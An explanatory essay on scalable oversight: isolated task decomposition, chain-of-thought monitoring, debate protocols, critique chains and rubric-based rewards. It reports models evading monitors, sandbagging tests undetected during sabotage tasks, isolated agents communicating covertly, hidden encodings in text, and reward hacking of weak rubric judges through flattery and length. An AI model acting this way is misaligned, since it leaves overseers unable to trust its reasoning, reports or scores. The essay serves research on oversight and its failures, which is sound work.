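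A complete and honest record of a model's reasoning may still contain nothing alarming. One commenter on a proposal to oversee models through their written reasoning objected that an AI could do great harm as a side effect, without thinking about people at all. The overseer would have to predict the consequences of a complicated plan herself. Splitting the plan into isolated steps could make this harder, because someone checking a single step doesn't see the whole plan. Yudkowsky earlier made a similar point about good people who each carry out one line of a program.

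Isolation also has to hold in practice. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report for METR that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

### An experiment with separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether isolation makes a model's stated reasoning a better guide to its answers. The experiments used one model of the Claude 1.3 generation and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

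The model either wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote subquestions and answered them in a single context, or wrote subquestions that separate calls answered without seeing the original question. In the third method, one call received only "When was the band The Shins formed?" and answered 1996. A final call then received the original question with all the subquestions and their answers.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the model used its reasoning by planting a mistake in one step, having the model rewrite everything after it, and checking whether the final answer changed. In another test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning they examined, so any loss of accuracy came from an influence the reasoning omitted.

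| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing out subquestions, which doesn't require isolation, produced most of the 24-point improvement on planted mistakes. Separate contexts added only about 5 of those points. The test is also flawed because a model that notices and corrects a planted mistake appears to ignore its reasoning.

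Isolation helped much more against the suggested answer. Answering subquestions within one context made the model more suggestible than an ordinary chain of thought did, and moving them to separate contexts cut the loss by about two-thirds. The calls that answered the subquestions didn't include the suggestion unless a subquestion repeated it. The remaining 9.2 points probably come from the calls that split the question and wrote the final answer, since both included the user's message. The final call could also ignore subanswers that didn't fit the answer it favoured. An engineer could remove this influence only by hiding the suggestion from those calls too, which requires knowing in advance that it is there.

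The size of the benefit depends on the bias. When all the example questions in the prompt had "A" as the right answer, none of the three ways of reasoning lost more than 3 points. These results also come from one old model answering short questions, so they don't show how much isolation would help a reasoning model on a long task.

### Reading the chain of thought instead

The main alternative to isolation is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model checks an end-to-end model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers don't have to split the task, so they keep the model's full performance, but they accept a weaker standard than Ought did. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can give a monitor useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. If a model that is supposed to fix a program writes that it will edit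 the tests instead, the monitor can raise an alarm, even if the rest of the chain doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* gives two reasons to expect such evidence. A transformer, the standard design for language models, can do only so much computation before it writes the next token, so it has to write out part of any sufficiently complicated reasoning. Agents also tend to write down their plans and often fail to keep information out of their chain of thought when told to.

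Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to quantify the first reason by measuring how long a sequence of dependent computations can be without passing through something readable. They want AI systems with a high serial depth overall but a low opaque depth. For example, a model with 100 layers that writes 20,000 tokens can do up to about 2 million layers of computation in sequence, but no more than about 100 of them lie between one written token and the next. Isolation doesn't improve this measure, because a single chain of thought already passes through text at every token. It does remove the internal states stored from earlier in the context.

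The measure depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a text output as readable if the model learned what its tokens mean by imitating material that people can understand. The definition also requires that developers haven't added outputs without such meanings, changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, or passed training gradients back through the text. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify the text, even if it makes the text illegible. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training starts. But messages between two steps that had learned the "list the arms" code through reinforcement learning would still count as readable, so a low depth doesn't show that messages are honest.

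The second reason looks weaker since September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, a decrease that Astra's model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls "substantial". Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

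OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. On more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading the chain of thought.

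The limit OpenAI describes is a problem for small isolated steps because they need little reasoning. A strong model can do such a step without writing out its reasoning, so an overseer learns little from the chain of thought and has to rely on the step's inputs and outputs.

A sharp rise in hidden depth probably doesn't explain Astra's decline. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of the company's current models within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to explain the decline either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak relationship between capability and monitorability in small reasoning models, and its direction varied by model and subject.

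Some safety researchers are more worried about what other companies will do next. Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once. According to Fortune (2026), several experts feared that this would set a precedent and lead to models whose reasoning is completely opaque, even if it hadn't made Astra harder to monitor. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes research on designs that instead make models write out more of their reasoning.

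### Weaker models and more scaffolding

Christiano argued in 2023 that, at any given level of capability, relying on agents built from language models is safer than relying on larger language models. Such an agent takes steps that people would approve of and passes understandable text between them. Better scaffolding also lets a weaker model reach the same level of capability. Christiano thought that a misaligned model becomes more likely to deceive people as the part that developers optimise end to end grows more complex, so he preferred interfaces that people design.

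One commenter doubted that AI was heading this way. He knew of no task, apart from contrived ones, where giving subproblems to separate processes beat good prompting, and he expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments. Christiano thought end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference to model performance, and gave a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context would obviously help about as much as chain of thought had.

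The commenter was closer to right about performance. Reinforcement learning on outcomes produced OpenAI's large gains in competitive programming, and decomposition that hides context from each step hasn't produced a comparable general gain. Christiano also predicted that models trained on outcomes would still use human tools and reason in steps that at least look human, which has mostly held so far. His safety argument doesn't depend on the performance forecast because it compares systems of equal capability, but developers will adopt the safer system only if it is also competitive.

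The 2024 post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* goes further and objects to open-ended reinforcement learning itself. A model that only imitates human text has little reason to plan ahead or deceive strategically, and a developer can chain many simple calls to it. Once rewards depend on the final result, the post argues, we can no longer trust the chain of thought, because the model may learn to write text that looks logical but encodes extra information for its own use.

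A critic in the comments replied that letting a weaker model reason in text is safer than building a stronger one that does the same work internally. He agreed that adding reinforcement learning to a given model makes it riskier, and considered Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking riskier than Gemini 2.0 Flash. So the two sides were partly answering different questions. If you are deciding whether to train a given model further, the post has the stronger argument. If you need a certain capability and can choose how to get it, the critic may be right, provided the reasoning stays readable.

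He also suggested paraphrasing the chain periodically to remove information hidden in the choice of words. The post's author liked the idea but expected that a model with strong enough incentives would find a way round it. Paraphrasing suits isolated steps particularly well, since another model can reword each message before the next step reads it. It would destroy the "list the arms" code, but not a hint in the message's meaning.

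### Why checkable steps cost performance

An isolated step is easy to check because it can't use anything outside its inputs, and it performs worse for the same reason. Whoever writes the inputs has to know in advance what the step will need, whereas a single chain of thought could look up a missing detail in the wider context. Suppose a task has ten steps, each needs one detail from the wider context, and each step's inputs independently include that detail 90% of the time. If nothing later repairs an omission, all ten steps get what they need only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time.

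Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed this problem. Their model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, then repeated them instead of fixing them. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Ordinary chain of thought added 6.3 points to that score, while isolated subquestions added only 2.1. Writing subquestions within one context lowered accuracy very little compared with chain of thought, so nearly all the loss came from the isolation. In later tests with matched budgets, designs that split the question also tended to do worse than a single call.

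Having to write down reasoning can also make decisions worse. Another commenter on the proposal to oversee written reasoning called this a "legibility penalty", meaning that many decisions are easier to make than to justify. He thought the penalty mattered less in mathematical proofs and programming, where people can trust the result regardless of how the model found it. A doctor who recognises an illness at a glance might do worse if she had to describe the case to a colleague in 50 words and let him decide.

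These costs are small for MAKER's moves and Lean's subgoals, whose inputs are short and complete, and largest in work like Cognition's coding.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether training a model to answer by decomposition would reduce the loss in performance. Rewarding the final answer might reduce it, but the steps could learn to communicate in private codes. Rewarding each step for handling its own inputs well, as Ought preferred, lowers that risk, but the steps would then not learn to supply what later steps need unless the reviewer thought to ask for it. Ought expected strong pressure to optimise components for overall results anyway. It hoped that a system could resist this pressure by having one component review proposed changes and reject any that blurred the roles of the others. However, it acknowledged that such systems would shift towards outcome training more easily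 than outcome-trained systems would shift the other way.

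## Can a slow, decomposed overseer supervise an end-to-end model?

Isolated steps are easy to check but perform worse, and a decomposed system has this disadvantage every time it answers a question. Developers could instead let the deployed model reason in one long chain of thought and decompose only the oversight. During training, an overseer would split the check of the model's answer into small pieces. The overseer can be slow because developers only need it for a limited number of answers.

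### Scoring answers with an amplified overseer

The training loop is the same as DeepSeek's, except that an amplified overseer, rather than a fixed rule, scores each answer. The overseer can put subquestions to copies of the model.

Suppose the model is asked whether a trial used a placebo, and answers that the control group received the liquid from the suspension without the drug. The overseer might ask one copy whether the paper contains a passage saying this, another whether the passage describes the control group, and another whether participants could have told the bottles apart. Each copy sees one subquestion and one piece of the paper, and the overseer combines the replies into a score. The model itself could find the passage by any method.

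Christiano and his colleagues allowed for such a reward in 2018, and Hubinger calls the method approval-based amplification. It loosens the limit that imitation puts on the model, because the overseer's tree only has to recognise a good answer, not produce one. For example, anyone can check proposed prime factors of a very large number by multiplying them, even when nobody knows how to find those factors. Hubinger expects approval to give a more capable system than imitation if people are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them.

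It is harder to say what approval training leads to. Perfect imitation would reproduce a tree of people. Perfect approval training would instead give a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model maximises the approval of a person advised by an earlier model. A model can earn approval with bad ideas that sound convincing. If those ideas fail quickly, the developers will notice, but if they take years to fail, the method will look better than it is.

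In recursive reward modelling, which DeepMind's safety researchers proposed in 2018, developers train a reward model to predict a person's feedback and train an agent to earn high scores from it. That agent helps the person evaluate another agent on harder tasks, and the process repeats on still harder ones. The reward can cover a long series of actions, so an agent can learn strategies whose benefits appear only at the end. Hubinger warns that if such agents value the final outcome differently, they could compete for control of the tree of agents, which would hurt both safety and performance.

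### What the checks cost

Let the cost of generating one answer be 1. If a check costs $c$ times as much, and the developer checks a share $q$ of the answers, the average cost per answer is

$$1 + qc.$$

If a checker uses 100 times as much compute as generating an answer, running it on 1% of answers adds $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ times the generation compute, which doubles the total. A pipeline that takes 100 times the compute of a single call uses that much on every answer.

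During reinforcement learning, though, every answer needs a score. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run generated about 5.3 million responses (10,400 steps, 32 questions per step, 16 responses per question). Checking all of them with this overseer would take as much compute as generating 532 million answers. The developer can instead have the overseer check a sample and train a reward model to predict its verdicts. If we measure compute in generated answers, the added compute per training answer is $g + qc$, where $g$ is the compute per reward-model score, $q$ is the fraction of answers checked, and $c$ is the compute per check. With $g = 0.1$ and 1% of answers checked, that is 1.1, or about 5.9 million generations over the whole run. With 0.1% checked, it falls to 0.2 per answer.

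This extra compute is needed only during training. If the finished model answers a billion questions, 5.9 million generations add about 0.6% to the compute per answer. This fits Christiano's wish for the overhead to fall towards zero as a share of resources, and the deployed model keeps whatever advantage it gets from reasoning end to end.

The saving depends on the reward model, which is open to reward hacking. According to *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a fixed reward model becomes a worse guide as the model it trains improves. The overseer therefore has to keep checking new answers throughout training. Hubinger likewise warned that training a model to predict a human judge's decisions could create its own safety and competitiveness problems.

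Developers can also audit a share of answers after deployment, but auditing a small share reveals rare failures slowly. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the developer checks 1% at random, a million answers will contain about 100 harmful ones, and the checks will catch about one of them. These audits can show that a model needs retraining, but they can't prevent a one-off disastrous action.

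### What the overseer has to find out

Even checks that take little effort are useful only if the overseer can learn what the model knew when it wrote the answer. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the aim as learning "anything that a machine learning model knows". If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also report those consequences. An overseer who knew everything the model knew could foresee the effects of a harmful plan and train the model not to make such plans.

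Copies of the model help the overseer, but a model that has learned to act well on some knowledge hasn't necessarily learned to answer questions about it. The commenter on *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* who wanted to train the agent and the question-answerer together expected that a question-answerer added afterwards couldn't use the regularities the agent had learned from its main objective. It would then be "dumber than the policy", too weak to provide a good reward or to specify which behaviour would be catastrophic.

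Some knowledge may also have no short explanation. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from generalising over data. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. An overseer who works through small subquestions can check only the part of the model's knowledge that can be put into such steps.

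### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even when an argument consists of small, readable steps, the overseer has to find the wrong one. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem while testing debate, a method in which two copies of a model defend different answers before a judge. In their tests, people played both the debaters and the judges. The debaters break their arguments into claims and pick one claim to argue further each round, so the judge looks at one path through a large argument.

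Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored, though efficient tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims must be false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. The same problem recurs each time the dishonest debater splits the ranges further. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake somewhere.

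Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that errors are much easier to find in the proof of a primality test. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. A wrong answer eventually rests on several false claims that sound like an honest debater's, and neither debater knows which claims are false.

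Honest arguments can look almost the same as dishonest ones, since they too can be long and one error can ruin them. Any step the judge inspects in an honest argument is right, but so is nearly every step in a dishonest one. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step of the honest argument.

If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding the error, and 950 have a 95% chance. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, about 29 random checks give a 95% chance of finding an error when it does fail. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. For those decisions, the effort $c$ of a check grows with the length of the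 argument, and the overseer does no better than someone who reads all of it.

This limits amplified overseers as well as debate, since both save effort by inspecting only part of an implicit tree. Lean avoids the problem for formal proofs because it checks every step with little compute.

### Rewarding probabilities

One reply is to give up recursion and have the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, so that an honest debater can win efficiently. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-readable version of a computation can be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own version is short.

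*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but changes each side's task. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns more the larger the error is. The protocol measures the error by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims and, in the last round, with a human's judgement.

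Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of a composite number into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one claim is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. The range the prover picks probably doesn't contain it, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. She can't show that he is wrong, and because he also gave the original claim a low probability, she earns almost nothing. Under the older rules, he would have lost for failing to find the factor.

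An honest prover can still win, but only with a stable argument, in which small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of these positive studies would erase the majority, so $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are. A proof whose $q$ steps all have to be right is much less stable. If one step picked at random is wrong, each step has only a $1/q$ chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so $\rho = q$.

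The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones, because it can't distinguish the correct ones from dishonest ones. That makes it safe but less useful, and nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subquestion that might come up.

The guarantee can also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's work includes the factor $q2^{3q}$, which is 128 for two subclaims per round and 163,840 for five. For a tree of 781 calls with five subquestions each, the theorem guarantees no saving over running the whole tree. The saving appears for much larger problems whose arguments are very stable relative to the number of subclaims. The estimator is also built from the prover's own abilities, so the theorem doesn't cover an overseer much weaker than the model.

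The paper contains no experiments. Its July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier preprint's definition of stability.

### Critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues tested a different way to make checking easier. They suggested that if judging an answer is easier than producing one, judging a critique might be easier than writing one, and so on for critiques of critiques. In their procedure, a first-level critic reads two answers to a question and gives its own answer with reasons. A second-level critic reads both answers and two of these critiques, and a third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques.

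They first tried this with 32 graduates on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. They counted a critique of critiques as about five answers' worth of effort (two answers, two critiques and the critique of critiques itself) and compared it with votes that took the same effort.

| Questions | One answer | Vote over answers | Vote over critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
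| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The second level of criticism beat a vote over answers on every set. But its lead over a vote over critiques was at most 4 points, and one question is worth 1.6 points, so the second level added little beyond what chance could explain.

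The case that matters for oversight is people judging a model that outperforms them. Wen and colleagues chose mathematics and English questions on which Qwen models beat the participants. On the mathematics questions, people scored 43.8% alone and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. People who read two of the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70.3%. Across both subjects and two sizes of model, people beat the model's previous stage in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 8.6 points. But in three of the four settings, their accuracy fell from the second level to the third. The results table also doesn't include a vote at equal effort for comparison.

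Models did worse as critics. When shown one right answer and one wrong one, Gemma2 9B gave the right answer 42.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B did so 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, Qwen gave a right answer in 1.1% of cases. Higher levels hardly improved on this, so the critics mostly passed on the answers from the level below. These models are small and old, and newer ones may criticise better, but an automated overseer built this way needs critics that can tell right answers from wrong ones at the lowest level.

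### Rubrics as rewards

Developers already use a simpler kind of decomposed judge in training, one that grades answers against a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, such as "names the correct diagnosis" or "warns about the drug interaction". A model judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, mostly from a known good answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Judging each criterion separately for every answer would take 112 to 320 calls per question, so the judge could cost more than the model it trains.

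In one experiment on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored against doctors' criteria, a model trained on a judge's overall mark out of ten scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Training with rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, so splitting up the judgement helped about as much as showing the judge a reference answer. Rubrics written from reference answers reached 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. Rubrics also made every judge agree more with human preferences, and small judges improved the most.

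A judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark got the best results. It did better than a judge that decided each criterion separately and added up fixed weights. Some of the difference may come from the weights, which Gunjal and colleagues set by hand, but the result suggests that it is better to split up the instructions than the judging.

A judge can also grade individual criteria incorrectly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the judge's newly credited criteria a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

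| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The same pattern of rejected credits appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

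The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal shares. They accepted answers that met only part of a compound criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria more finely could remove some of the first kind of mistake, but it wouldn't help a judge that accepts the wrong claim when a criterion asks for only one.

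The rubric as a whole failed more seriously. Even with the strong judge, strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less factually correct, concise and relevant. An answer can therefore pass most of its small checks and be worse overall. Barnes and Christiano saw something similar in their debates, where every claim could be true and the overall impression misleading. They added a question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything said in that round. A rubric-based overseer could do the same with one more call to a judge, which would read the whole answer without the rubric.

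Researchers have also looked for ways to detect such failures. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers give a judge known biases and watch a model learn to exploit them. It lists flattery, self-praise and long answers as typical exploits. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with exact checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

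A strong judge can also serve as an occasional auditor. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers to a separate set of questions every 20 training steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant, so a widening gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge. This is the audit formula with a very small $q$. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's reward showed no sign of the peak.
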